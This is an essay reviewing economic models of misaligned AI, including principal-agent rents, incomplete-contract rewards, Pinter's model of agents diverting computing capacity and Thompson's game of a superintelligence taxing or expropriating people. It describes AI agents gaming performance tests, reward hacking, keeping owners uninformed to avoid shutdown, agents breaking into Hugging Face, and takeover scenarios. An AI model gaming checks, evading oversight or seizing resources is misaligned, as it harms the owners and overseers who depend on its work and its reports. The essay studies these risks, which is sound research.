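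Korinek did identify a way that disobedience could enter the analysis. In his January 2018 slides, he suggests that the economy might move away from the maximum for humans because sufficiently intelligent machines earn "agency rents", the extra rewards an agent can keep because its employer cannot fully monitor it. For example, if a fuel buyer can hide 5% of the budget, the company may have to let him keep some of it or pay him more to be honest. The slides don't derive how large such rents would be for an AI system, which a model of misalignment would need to calculate.

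By 2026 he was addressing misalignment more directly, though outside the symmetric model. His talk distinguishes direct alignment, where an AI system does what its operator wants, from social alignment, where it serves society's goals. A recommendation system that keeps people watching but polarises them is directly aligned and socially misaligned. His solutions are better engineering for direct misalignment and better institutions for social misalignment.

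Economists have written little about machines that don't do what people want, perhaps partly because the problem was left to engineers. Hadfield and Koh give economists a larger role. They compare a designer who can't specify everything an AI should aim for to an employer who can't write a contract that covers every situation, a problem economists have studied for decades.

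## Contracts and property rights when an AI has its own aims

Economists have long studied the principal-agent problem that the freight company would face with a human fuel buyer. They work out, in theory, how much the principal (here the company) loses when the agent (the buyer) has his own aims.

Suppose the buyer could divert part of the budget. He would gain 5, and the company would lose 20 because its trucks would run short of fuel. An audit catches him with probability p, in time to undo the damage. He has no savings, so the company can't fine him, but it can offer a bonus b that he loses if an audit catches him. Honesty then earns him b. Theft earns him b + 5 if nobody notices and nothing otherwise, so he stays honest if

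b ≥ (1 − p) × (b + 5)

which simplifies to b ≥ 5 × (1 − p)/p. If audits catch 80% of thefts, a bonus of 1.25 is enough. If they catch half, the bonus has to be 5. If they catch only 20%, it has to be 20, and the company does better to pay no bonus and lose an average of 16 to theft.

The bonus is an agency rent of the kind that Korinek suggested AI systems might earn. Competition for the job doesn't remove it, because an applicant who offered to work for a smaller bonus would steal. (Applicants who could leave a large enough deposit would not need the bonus.)

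Worse audits raise the company's loss, but never above 20, because the buyer in the example has no way to cause a larger one. People who disagree about applying this theory to AI mostly disagree about whether such a limit exists.

### Rewards as incomplete contracts

The employer's problem would disappear if she could write and enforce a complete contract, which fixes the agent's reward for every action in every circumstance. Almost no real contract is complete. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, give the example of an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It looks complete, but the parties don't mean it to apply if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

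AI designers face the same difficulty. Many AI systems learn from a reward function, a formula that scores what they do, and designers can't anticipate every situation it will score. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing game, and the system scored highly by circling the targets without finishing the race. Designers also leave gaps in the reward function because they don't know how to teach a system what they want, or because they plan to revise the reward later, much as businesses sign contracts they expect to renegotiate.

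Employees bring their own aims to a job, while a designer chooses what an AI should aim for. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that this difference shrinks once training begins. An AI with a faulty reward pursues that reward even though its designer wants something else, so each may gain at the other's expense.

AI designers can draw some fairly specific advice from research on contracts. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that strong rewards for measurable work can draw effort away from work that nobody can measure. A school may therefore do better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to pay them for test scores. By the same reasoning, the designer of a self-driving car might reward speed only weakly because she can't reliably reward consideration for other drivers.

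Some economists have since applied this idea to machine learning. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) treat a program that classifies cases as having two jobs, learning to tell the cases apart and choosing how to label them. They found that common engineering adjustments give the right incentive for choosing labels but can weaken the incentive to learn.

Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the ability to get your way in practice. The freight company's owner may have every right to switch off her AI system, but if she depends on it to tell her when something is wrong, she has little real authority over it. A system that aimed to avoid interference would then have a reason to keep her uninformed.

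The theory also includes a radical solution, selling the firm to the agent. If the fuel buyer owned the freight company, he would gain nothing by stealing from it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield interpret this as giving an AI system a reward that covers everything its owner cares about, which they acknowledge restates the alignment problem. Literally selling the firm to the AI would solve the incentive problem but leave people without the profits.

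Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield favor an approach drawn from law, in which AI systems can consult laws and social norms to fill in what their instructions leave out. Suppose a company pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and a vase stands in her path. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around the vase because she knows she might otherwise have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock it over.

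Knowing a norm may not be enough to make an agent follow it. A human worker avoids breaking a vase partly because someone can make her pay for it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and took part anyway.

### What happens when the objective leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models what a capable system does with an incomplete objective. In the model, a person cares about several features of the world, the system's objective covers only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs.

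Their example is a system that recommends online content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Her utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100, which represents users' limited attention. She puts only revenue and engagement into the objective because diversity and well-being are harder to measure. The table shows how the system changes from an invented starting point.

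| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | System's objective | Designer's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point for the designer | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The system helps at first but then pushes too far, because it will give up any amount of diversity and well-being for slightly more revenue and engagement.

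Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that, under certain conditions, pursuing any fixed objective that omits something the person values eventually makes her worse off without limit. Roughly, the conditions are that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, and that at least one omitted feature can fall very low. In the table, diversity and well-being stop falling at zero, so the designer ends up only about 2 units worse off than she started. An incomplete objective therefore doesn't guarantee a catastrophe. The harm from a content feed has a limit, but it is harder to name one for a system that controls food or weapons.

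They consider two remedies. The first is to prevent the system from affecting the omitted features. Every gain in its objective is then a real gain for the designer, provided the objective values the remaining features as she does. But this can make the system useless. In the table, diversity and well-being take up 98 of the 100 units of attention at the start, and revenue and engagement are already as high as the other 2 allow, so the system can't improve them.

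The other remedy is to keep revising the objective. The designer tells the system to improve whatever matters most at the moment, checks the result and changes the instruction. In the example, she would let it raise revenue and engagement until all four features reached 5, and then stop it. This works if the system wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for her to react, and doesn't interfere with her ability to revise its objective or switch it off. Most employers can assume the last condition holds, but it is the one most in doubt for an AI system with its own aims.

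*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies systems whose fixed objective scores only outcomes. In one example, a coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid. An agent acting at random would do little harm, since getting a change accepted takes some skill, but a superintelligent agent could find extreme ways to score well on an imperfect measure. The paper proves that, under its conditions, such an objective is safe only if the designer supplies an impractical amount of information about what she wants or something limits the agent's abilities. With the right limit, the agent is valuable as well as safe.

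An economist who treats AI as an input usually assumes that a more capable system is worth more to its owner. These results show how that assumption can fail without any malice in the system. But the results depend on the system's objective staying fixed, and companies do revise their systems' objectives.

### Are agency losses usually small?

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described two ways people could gradually lose influence over the future. In one, AI makes everyone much better at pursuing whatever is easy to measure. Companies raise profits by manipulating customers, and police forces reduce complaints while people feel safer without being safer. In the other, training produces systems that seek influence for themselves. These systems meet whatever standard people set, until a wave of failures begins that people can't recover from.

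In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2019) replied that such fears don't fit the large literature on agency. He thinks losses grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work, so a principal who gets twice as much done is still better off. Economists typically model agents as perfectly rational, and so as clever as possible, yet still find modest losses. Hanson suspects that a twelve-year-old king who needs advisers would do better with cleverer ones. He thinks anyone who considers AI a special case has to show why.

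The fuel example supports Hanson as long as the audits stay equally good, because doubling the sums then only doubles the bonus. But if the buyer also becomes harder to catch, and audits find 40% of thefts instead of 80%, the bonus rises from 1.25 to 15. Hanson himself lists hidden actions and easy coordination between agents among the things that make agency problems worse. Both seem likely for AI systems, many of which may be copies of one another.

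Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, asked Christiano whether his story of AI risk required enormous agency rents. He said it didn't, because ordinary rents would make AI systems rich, and people would then face a new competitor. He compared this to the rise of China, which he thinks makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict.

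Suppose AI earns 60 of an economy's 100 units of annual income and keeps 5% of that as rents. Its owners lose 3 units a year, which Hanson could fairly call modest. But AI systems that reinvested these rents could eventually own most of the machines, as in the earlier example of compound growth. Models of agency measure what the agent gains from the job. They don't count harm he later does with the money as an agency rent, even if he buys a gun and shoots his employer.

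Hanson and Christiano agree that rents are how AI systems could become rich while people own them. Carlier and Davidson found no work on how large these rents would be, and they thought new models could help to estimate them. (Pinter's model of delegation is a later attempt at part of this.) They were more doubtful about what existing models show, for several reasons:

- The principal usually knows every action open to the agent. Fears about AI are often about actions that nobody thought of.
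- The principal is rarely less capable than the agent. Carlier and Davidson consulted several contract theorists and found only two papers in which she is.
- Courts enforce every contract.

The economist Daniel Garrett has said that it is easy to write a model in which the principal overlooks a harmful action and ends up rewarding it. He suggested that economists rarely write such models because the conclusion follows so directly. If he is right, the absence of such disasters from the literature reflects what economists find interesting to prove, and is little evidence of how likely the disasters are.

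Hanson answered in the comments that people can complain about any theory's assumptions, and that simple models such as supply and demand are useful even though their conclusions follow quickly. He also noted that real employers overlook things all the time. This is some evidence that employers can usually survive their oversights, but it comes from a world where employers and employees have similar abilities and the police can enforce the law against both.

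Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, gave historical examples of Hanson's young king. Edward V of England lost his throne, and probably his life, to his protector, who became Richard III. The ten-year-old king Athitayawong of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, reigned for 36 days before his main administrator deposed him. One reader objected that Armstrong had picked out the failures, and that the useful comparison is how often child and adult rulers lose their thrones. The objection is correct. The examples show how much an agent can take when no court can punish him, but not that clever advisers are worse on average.

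### Alignment with an owner and with everyone else

Even a perfect contract protects only the people who sign it. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct alignment, which is with an AI's operator, from social alignment, which is with society.

Suppose the freight company's AI system finds a night route that saves the company 10 and costs residents 25 in lost sleep. If the company wants the saving, a system that takes the route is directly aligned, and better engineering would only make it follow the company's wishes more closely. The residents' lost sleep is what economists call an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the transaction. The residents need one of the usual remedies, which are a tax, a ban or a right to compensation.

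Korinek and Balwit propose enforcing existing norms on those who develop and operate AI, and designing new norms that apply directly to AI systems. Enforcing norms on the company is not enough if the freight system stops obeying it. A tax of 25 on the night route leads the company to drop the route, but the residents benefit only if the system follows the company's new instructions. Social alignment through taxes on owners therefore depends on direct alignment.

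Economists can study most social misalignment while treating AI as an ordinary input, because the conflict is between people. A factory that pollutes a river, for example, can create such a conflict without having any aims. Economists can therefore do valuable work on this kind of alignment without considering an AI with aims of its own.

### Property depends on power

Contracts, fines, taxes and property all require somebody who can enforce them. Kulveit points out that owning something often just means that a government or company keeps a row in a database. The row is worth something only while somebody has the force, the information and the will to defend it. On this view, an economist who assumes secure property is also assuming something about who holds power. Assuming secure property rules out theft, one of Korinek's two routes by which machines could gain resources.

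AI systems might well want property rights in their dealings with each other, but that would not necessarily protect people. Settlers in many colonies had secure titles among themselves while they took land from the people who already lived there.

Thompson summarises another reason an AI might hold back, from Joshua Gans's 2018 paper *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*. An AI whose only aim is to make paperclips could seize more resources by delegating the work to other AI systems, but it may prefer not to because it might be unable to control them. As their principal, it would face the same problem that people face with AI.

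Gans's argument requires alignment to remain difficult even for a very capable AI. If the AI learned to build helpers that reliably shared its goal, it would no longer have this reason for restraint. The argument also doesn't apply to an AI that took resources without helpers. Thompson assumes that the AI can control any helpers it uses, which makes his case for restraint harder to make.

### Thompson's superintelligence

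Thompson considers a superintelligence that wants to make paperclips and gives no weight to human welfare. To make them, it needs zinc, which people own. He asks when it would trade for the zinc and when it would steal it. The numbers below are invented, but they follow his rankings of the outcomes.

In the simplest game, people can still punish the AI. Theft is worth 10 to it, trade is worth 4, and punishment leaves it with −5. People lose 8 if a theft goes unpunished. If they would lose 3 by punishing the AI, they will do it, and the AI foresees this and trades. If they would lose 12, they do better to accept the loss of 8, so the AI steals, even though its aims are the same as before.

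Now suppose the AI is too strong to punish, but people can flee to the territory of a rival AI. It can take everything, which is worth 10 this year and only 2 in each later year, once people have moved much of their production away. Or it can skim 6 every year and leave people enough to make them stay. Skimming is at least as good for the AI if

δ × (S − s) ≥ S − T

where S is the first year's gain from taking everything, s is what it gets in each later year, and T is the yearly gain from skimming. The AI's patience, δ, is the value it places today on receiving one unit next year. With these numbers, it skims if δ is at least 0.5. At δ = 0.9, skimming forever is worth 60 and taking everything is worth 28.

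The same formula applies when a single AI rules everyone and no one can leave. The AI can tax people moderately or take everything, but taking everything reduces its later income because people have less reason to produce, or fewer means. Thompson borrows this idea from Mancur Olson, who argued that a secure autocrat has an interest in his subjects' prosperity. The AI might commit itself to a fixed tax rate, because people who trust the limit will produce more.

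Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, since it can be backed up and has no natural lifespan. Some researchers have proposed giving AI systems short-term preferences to stop them from seeking power. Thompson warns against this because, in his model, it is the short-sighted AI that takes everything.

In his bleakest case, the AI has only one chance to take anything. People respond by producing no more than they need to live, which leaves little to steal. Suppose trade is worth 4 to the AI and ignoring people is worth 2. The AI then pays for zinc in advance if it values later delivery at least half as much as delivery today. People deliver the zinc as promised because the AI would otherwise take what little they have.

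This game leaves out the obvious option of forced labor. If a farmer hasn't grown any grain to steal, a bandit can threaten him until he does. Thompson discusses slavery separately, as a version of the single ruler with a long-term stake. He argues that a patient owner would give slaves food, healthcare and education whenever doing so raised the value he could extract from them over time.

He concludes that the worst outcome requires three conditions at once:

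1. People cannot credibly punish the AI.
2. They have no way to leave.
3. The AI is short-sighted.

Some of the outcomes he counts as avoiding catastrophe are still dreadful. For example, people who pay tax forever to a ruler they can't remove have permanently lost control, which Growiec and Prettner count in their p(doom).

### When the land is worth more than the people

The skimming and taxing AIs spare people because people are productive. Both games assume that T, what the AI earns each year from people who keep working, is greater than s, what it earns each year from whatever remains after it has taken everything. Thompson defends the value of human output with comparative advantage. Even if the AI is better than people at everything, including mining zinc, its attention may be worth more on harder problems, in which case it gains by leaving the mining to them.

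Comparative advantage implies that the AI can gain from people's work if they are there anyway, but that work may still be worth less than the land, energy and materials that keep them alive. Kulveit adds that an AI that needs more labour can start another copy of itself, so people's work saves it only the cost of running the copy.

Suppose people pay the AI 30 a year in tax. If it takes everything instead, it gets 50 in the first year and uses people's land and energy for itself from then on. The table shows how the AI's choice between taxing people and taking everything depends on what the land and energy earn without people.

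| Yearly earnings without people (s) | Patience needed to choose taxing (δ) | Value of taxing forever at δ = 0.95 | Value of taking everything at δ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 600 | 240 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 600 | 430 |
| 28 | 0.91 | 600 | 582 |
| 30 | No level is enough | 600 | 620 |
| 60 | No level is enough | 600 | 1,190 |

Once s reaches 30, the AI takes everything however patient it is. Above 30, a more patient AI gains more by taking everything instead of taxing. With s at 60, it gains 590 if δ is 0.95 but only 50 if δ is 0.5. If fighting and damage during the seizure reduced its gain by 100, only the impatient AI would leave people in place, which is the opposite of what Thompson's warning against short-sighted AI implies.

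His other protections weaken too. People can flee to a rival, but they can't take the land with them, and a rival that also earns more without people has no reason to attract them. Their threat to stop working would do little to deter an AI that would rather have their land. Punishment is the exception, because an AI that expects to lose whatever it takes and be penalized as well has no reason to take it, however valuable it is. But people would need to remain able to punish AI systems that are becoming much more capable than they are.

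It is hard to say when s would overtake T. In the earlier example from Restrepo's model, a worker adds as much to output as 2 units of compute, so T is 2. An AI that cares only about output gains by keeping her alive if the land and energy that support her could run only 1 unit, but loses if they could run 3. Better hardware raises s, and better software may lower T, while a person's need for food stays about the same. This is Korinek's upkeep test applied to people instead of machines, because people now have to add more to output than their upkeep takes away.

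The comparison could stay favourable for a long time. An AI with cheap energy in space might find that taking people's farmland isn't worth the trouble. People may also remain better than robots at enough physical work to keep T high. Economists are well placed to study these questions about costs.

Thompson considers a self-sufficient AI that has no interest in what people own. He argues it would have little reason to steal, and that people might be able to pay it to limit side effects such as pollution. But an AI that has no use for human work could still want the land under people's houses. If people offered to pay it to leave them alone, it could take both the payment and the land.

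## Markets in which AI agents divert resources

The fuel buyer in the earlier example stole from one company, and the theft was too small to affect anybody's wages. If AI agents at thousands of companies all diverted resources at once, wages and prices would change, which would give each agent more or less reason to divert. To work out where wages, prices and diversion would settle, economists need a general equilibrium model, which covers a whole economy and lets prices adjust until supply equals demand in every market.

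In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements writing in a personal capacity, builds a model that keeps the Cobb–Douglas formula, with AI as an input beside labour. But an AI agent with its own objective decides how much of that input reaches production. The model therefore treats AI as both a factor of production and an economic agent.

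### What the agent weighs up

Each firm gives its agent a fixed amount of computing capacity, A. The agent uses a for the firm's work and diverts b to an unauthorised task, so A = a + b. The owner knows the agent's goal but can't enforce how it uses the capacity, which makes this a case of incomplete contracting. In Pinter's running example, a coding agent at a software firm uses some of its capacity to pass performance tests without delivering the software the firm wanted.

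The agent chooses b to make the following as large as possible:

J = m × Π(A − b) + ψ × log(1 + b/b0)

- Π(A − b) is the firm's profit when A − b of the capacity does useful work.
- m is the share of this profit that the owners can expect to keep. It is below 1 if there is a risk of a common loss, meaning an event that destroys part of everyone's output.
- The logarithm is the agent's score on the unauthorised task, and ψ is the weight the agent puts on it. The owner does not value the score at all.
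- b0 controls how quickly further diversion becomes less rewarding.

The agent diverts capacity until one more unit would add no more to its score than it would cost in expected profit. At that point

m × v = ψ/(b0 + b)

where v is the marginal profit from useful work, or what one more unit of useful capacity would add to profit. The table works this out for ψ = 6 and b0 = 1. The numbers are an illustration and do not come from Pinter's paper.

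| Situation | m | v | Diverted capacity, b |
|---|---|---|---|
| No risk of a common loss | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Risk of a common loss | 0.75 | 2 | 3 |
| No risk, but lower wages | 1 | 3 | 1 |

If ψ in the first row were 2 or less, the agent would divert nothing, so an AI system can have a misaligned objective without acting on it.

The basic model assumes that the agent also wants the firm to make money. Pinter suggests that it might want this because the firm's revenue pays for the agent's computing budget. The assumption is strong, and everything that restrains the agent in the model depends on it. An agent that cared only about its score would divert all its capacity, whatever happened to wages.

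### Wages as a restraint

Pinter calls the effect in the table's last row price discipline. It works as follows:

1. Agents everywhere divert more, which leaves less useful AI for production.
2. Workers produce less without useful AI to work with, so firms want fewer of them at the old wage.
3. The supply of labour is fixed, so wages fall until firms hire everyone again.
4. Cheaper labour makes the remaining useful AI more profitable at the margin.
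5. Agents value profit, so they divert less than they would have if wages had stayed the same.

In several of his examples, the exponent is 0.4 on labour and 0.2 on useful AI. Halving useful AI then lowers output and wages by 13% each and raises the marginal profit from useful AI by 74%. That profit would rise by 59% even if wages stayed the same, because each firm would have less useful AI. The fall in wages therefore adds only modestly to the restraint, at workers' expense.

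In Pinter's model, the wage restraint weakens when AI takes over more tasks and labour's share falls from 65% to 55%, since an economy that needs fewer workers gains less from cheap labour. But diversion also falls, from 11.4% of capacity to 6.6%, because useful AI can do more and so earns more. Output rises by about 5% and wages fall by about 11%. These results assume a fixed amount of AI. If automation leads firms to install more, the extra capacity can cancel the fall in diversion.

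### Expecting a loss can bring it about

Diversion at one firm can hurt others, as the break-in at Hugging Face did. Pinter represents this with a probability of a common loss that rises with total diversion, X:

q = 1 − e^(−ξX)

where ξ measures how dangerous diversion is. If people keep a fraction ρ of their income when the loss happens, then

m = 1 − (1 − ρ) × q

For example, a 50% chance of losing half of all income gives m = 0.75, the value in the second row of the illustration.

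The loss from a disaster reduces profit but doesn't lower the agent's score. A coding agent gets credit for passing a test today even if a disaster later wipes out the income from its software. A higher risk of disaster therefore makes useful work less attractive than pursuing the score, so agents divert more resources, which raises the risk further. If the loss cut the score and profit by the same proportion, this feedback would disappear, although diversion would still be dangerous.

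Because of this feedback, the same economy can have several possible outcomes. If agents expect little diversion, the risk of losing profits is low, so they pursue profit and divert little themselves. They divert a lot if they expect others to do the same, because they would probably lose any profits they earned. In one of Pinter's examples, three levels of diversion are consistent with what the agents expect. The last two columns follow from his parameters.

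| Capacity diverted | Chance of a common loss | Output before any loss (no diversion = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14% | 99 |
| 35% | 83% | 92 |
| 87% | 99% | 66 |

The middle outcome is unstable, meaning that a small error in expectations grows and leads away from it. The other two are stable. The example uses extreme parameters: a common loss destroys 99% of income, and even the best outcome carries a one-in-seven chance of such a loss.

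The example also shows how an economy could get stuck at high diversion. Suppose ψ rises gradually because each new generation of agents cares slightly more about its score. Diversion starts when ψ passes 0.020 and climbs to about 15% of capacity as ψ reaches 0.0272. Beyond that, no equilibrium with low diversion exists, and diversion jumps to about 90%. Returning ψ to 0.020 would not reverse the jump, because ψ would have to fall below 0.0167. Pinter does not model how an economy moves between equilibria, so this account assumes that agents' expectations start from what they see around them.

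Pinter measures the feedback with Γ, which is how much further diversion one more unit of diversion causes by raising the risk. If Γ is 0.5, an initial increase of one unit grows to 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 units. If Γ is 0.01, the feedback hardly matters.

Each agent considered so far is too small to affect wages or the common risk. That may be unrealistic if one provider runs the agents at many firms, so Pinter also considers a controller that coordinates them. The controller takes into account that diversion lowers its clients' wage bill, which makes diversion more attractive. With the risk held fixed and a labour exponent of 0.4, a controller that served every firm would behave as if ψ were two-thirds higher. But it also takes into account that diversion endangers all its clients' profits. Either effect can be larger, so coordination among AI agents, which many people fear, could make them more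 careful in this model.

### Too much AI, or too little

Firms in the basic model have a fixed amount of AI. When owners choose how much to install, they know that their own agents will divert some of it, but they take wages and the common risk as given. In an economy with one sector, they usually install too much, for three reasons:

- When all firms expand, they bid up wages. Useful AI becomes less profitable at the margin, and agents divert more of the new capacity than any single owner expected.
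- More diversion raises the common risk, which gives agents everywhere a further reason to divert.
- People are more likely to suffer the loss itself.

In a numerical example, owners install one unit of AI, but people would be best off with about 0.86 units. The last bit of capacity costs owners 0.200 and is worth 0.141 to society, both in units of welfare. The general result requires Γ to be below 1 and depends partly on timing. If owners commit to hiring workers before the agents act, the problem with wages disappears, but both problems with risk remain.

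An economy with two sectors can also have too little AI in one of them. In Pinter's example, consumers want software and devices together, software agents divert 61% of their capacity, and device agents divert 0.25%. Adding AI to the device sector raises device output, which makes software relatively scarce and raises its price. Useful work on software then pays better, so software agents return some of their capacity to it. Each extra unit of AI in devices lowers total diversion by 0.021 units, while each extra unit in software raises it by 0.634. Welfare would improve with slightly more AI in devices and slightly less in software.

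The exception seems fairly robust to changes in the agents' rewards. Pinter tried 27 combinations, and a small expansion of the device sector raised welfare in 25 of them. It lowered total diversion in only 14, so the benefit often came from better prices rather than greater safety. The exception disappears if buyers can easily substitute one good for the other, because the price of software then rises little when it becomes scarce.

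A government could respond with a charge on AI capacity. In the same example, a small charge on software AI raises welfare and a small charge on device AI lowers it. Charging both equally still raises welfare, and did so in all 27 combinations, which is useful for a government that can't tell which sector is the problem. But a common charge of 10% of the average marginal cost of installation is worth only as much to people as a 0.047% rise in consumption. Pinter uses these numbers only to show how the mechanism works, and says actual tax rates would require careful estimates.

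### Paying for verification

Owners may prefer to check on their agents. In Pinter's model, they can lower ψ by paying for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder to get credit for bad code.

If a firm in the first row of the earlier illustration reduces ψ from 6 to 4.5, its diversion falls from 2 to 1.25. If every firm does the same, useful production expands and firms compete for workers. Wages rise, and the marginal profit from useful AI might drop from 2 to 1.8. Diversion would then fall only to 1.5, so the reduction would be a third smaller than when one firm acts alone.

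Each owner ignores this effect on wages, so owners would buy slightly too much verification if there were no common risk. When there is one, verification also protects other firms, and owners may buy too much or too little.

The case for shifting spending from AI capacity to verification is stronger. Starting from the mix that owners would choose for themselves, a small shift raises welfare whenever diversion adds to the common risk, as long as Γ is below 1. At a given level of risk, better control makes up for the smaller amount of AI, so useful output stays the same while diversion falls. Everyone then gains from the lower risk. In Pinter's example, firms already buy enough verification to cut ψ by more than half, but their agents still divert about 37% of capacity.

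In this analysis, an owner who pays for more verification always gets an agent with less interest in the score. That would no longer hold if agents learned to recognise hidden tests.

### Asking AI models for the numbers

Nobody has measured how strongly AI agents at real firms value their scores. Pinter therefore asked four AI models, one each from the Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok families, to suggest values. Each gave three assessments of an imaginary population of 10,000 software firms over one year. The main questions were:

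- How strongly do the agents value the score compared with profit? (Most answers gave the share of capacity that agents would divert if there were no common risk.)
- How likely would a common loss be if agents diverted 10% of all capacity?
- What share of income would people keep after such a loss?

Under the central answers, agents divert between 1% and 6.6% of capacity, and the yearly chance of a common loss is between 0.1% and 1.3%. Multiplying that chance by the size of the loss gives an expected cost of at most about 0.24% of income a year. None of the twelve sets of answers produces a second equilibrium with high diversion. The feedback from risk is negligible, and in one case it raises diversion from 2% to 2.011%.

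These results are weak evidence that diversion is a small problem. The low figure for diversion comes mostly from the AI models' answers, as Pinter acknowledges, and his equations add only the small effect of risk. The answers also varied by model. Estimates of diversion without common risk were about 1% to 2% from Claude and GPT, and 4% to 6.5% from Gemini and Grok. The twelve answers are not twelve independent observations, because they came from only four models, which may have learned from much of the same text. Pinter also could not verify which model versions produced the answers.

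The models' less likely answers look much worse. Their upper estimates of the chance of a loss at 10% diversion ran from 8% to 30%. The models also described 36 scenarios, two of which imply a common loss with probabilities of about 68% and 83%. Pinter could produce three equilibria again by combining pessimistic values from one model's ranges, although no model had proposed that combination. He suggests next estimating the economic model from data on what agents divert and how they respond to prices and rewards. Until someone does this, the exercise is most useful for showing which numbers matter.

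### When the market selects the aims

Pinter's agents keep the same aims as wages and prices change. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024), which Hadfield and Koh described, the aims change because machines that make more copies of themselves become more common. The model represents AI as software that divides a machine's output between new machines and goods for people. Each new machine runs the same software, apart from occasional small copying errors.

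Suppose a well-designed machine produces 3 units, uses 1 to replace itself and leaves 2 for people. A copying error creates a machine that uses 1.1 for new machines and leaves 1.9 for people. If nobody can tell the two kinds apart, the number of faulty machines grows by 10% relative to the number of good ones with every generation.

If buyers can read the software perfectly, markets solve the problem without anyone planning it. Buyers pay less for the faulty machines, so firms use them less, until the machines disappear.

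The result changes if buyers see only a noisy signal of how each machine performs, however accurate that signal is. Smaller errors are harder to spot, so as an error shrinks, the market's penalty falls faster than the advantage the machine gains from it. With invented numbers, suppose an error of size x gives an advantage of x and attracts a penalty of 20x². The penalty for an error of 0.1 is 0.2, which exceeds the advantage, so the machine dies out. For an error of 0.01 the penalty is only 0.002, less than the advantage, so the machine spreads. Signals ten times as good would stop this error too, but not an error of 0.001. Small errors accumulate until machines produce only machines and people consume nothing. Ely and Szentes prove that this is the only stable equilibrium without perfect transparency.

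The proof doesn't depend on how long the process takes, but the time matters in practice. In the invented example, the error of 0.01 leaves a net advantage of 0.8%. If one machine in a million starts with this advantage, machines of that kind need about 1,700 generations to make up half the total. With a new generation every week, that is 33 years. People would have time to notice that machines were delivering fewer goods. They could also average the performance of many machines running the same software version, which would reveal errors too small to see in any one machine.

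*The Selfish Machine*, a paper on natural selection and advanced AI, raises a related objection to a similar argument by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks. Intelligent people with foresight choose which AI systems to build and keep, and can select for docility and obedience, so even a ruthless market may not favour selfish systems. The objection is convincing for traits that people can see, but Ely and Szentes are concerned with deviations that buyers can't see, where foresight helps less. *The Selfish Machine* also accepts that superintelligent systems that reproduced without human supervision could be a grave danger.

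In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) also lets agents' aims change as they interact, and asks whether the agents stay aligned in the long run. He combines evolutionary game theory with simulations in which a language model interprets a written constitution describing each agent's preferences. Simple altruism tends to do badly in evolutionary models because agents that always help others lose out to agents that accept the help and give nothing back. Chassang finds that a pragmatic form of norm enforcement looks more promising for long-term alignment than simple altruism or altruistic enforcement. Simulated agents may behave differently from commercial ones, but the result suggests that making each system kind may not be enough to keep a population of them aligned.

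Under these models, Pinter's results could look optimistic. Developers often keep and copy the systems that do best on tests. If those are the systems that care most about test scores, selection would raise ψ over time, and price discipline would have to restrain agents with a growing interest in diverting resources.

The model by Ely and Szentes also bears on Cowen's request for a formal model of the danger. Cowen made the request in 2023, and in October of that year Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-writes, reproduced the paper's abstract in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*.

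### Questions economists have left open

In the September 2025 version of their survey, Hadfield and Koh wrote that economists had largely focused on AI as a tool. The December version omits this remark and the summary of Ely and Szentes, but it also shortens the surrounding passages, so the cut doesn't necessarily mean that Hadfield and Koh changed their minds. The remark is useful evidence of what economists had studied by then, but it doesn't explain why they had this focus.

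Much of the survey consists of questions, several of them about Pinter's assumptions, such as that agents pursue a stable objective. Hadfield and Koh report experiments in which language models made choices as consistently as textbook economic agents, but they also report disagreement about whether the models' preferences are stable. They add that even if an AI agent is optimising something, nobody can be sure what.

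They also consider AI agents that shop on people's behalf. If each makes small, unrelated mistakes in a large market, the mistakes cancel out and prices still reflect what people want. But if millions of copies of one system all favour the same marketplace, the mistakes add up and prices become misleading. This would also weaken price discipline, which works only if agents can use prices to find where useful work is most valuable.

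One way to assign responsibility when an agent causes harm is to register every agent to a person or company that is legally liable for it. But Hadfield and Koh point out that the law rarely holds people liable for things they could neither foresee nor control. The alternative is to make AI agents legal persons, as corporations are, with their own assets that a court could seize. This would give AI systems something to lose, but it would also end the human ownership assumption. AI systems could then accumulate property legally, which is one of the two ways Korinek thought machines might gain resources at people's expense.

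### Where the model keeps people safe

Pinter's agents never own anything. All wages and dividends go to people, and diversion reduces what people get by reducing output, so it shows up in the production figures, whereas diverted income might not. The agents cannot spend their scores, and diverting capacity this year gives them no larger claim on capacity next year, so they cannot grow rich by reinvesting, as AI systems with property could.

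The agents' aims are also given from outside, and their owners know these aims, so the agents have no reason to hide them. Pinter mentions private information as a subject for later work, and it would probably make verification much harder.

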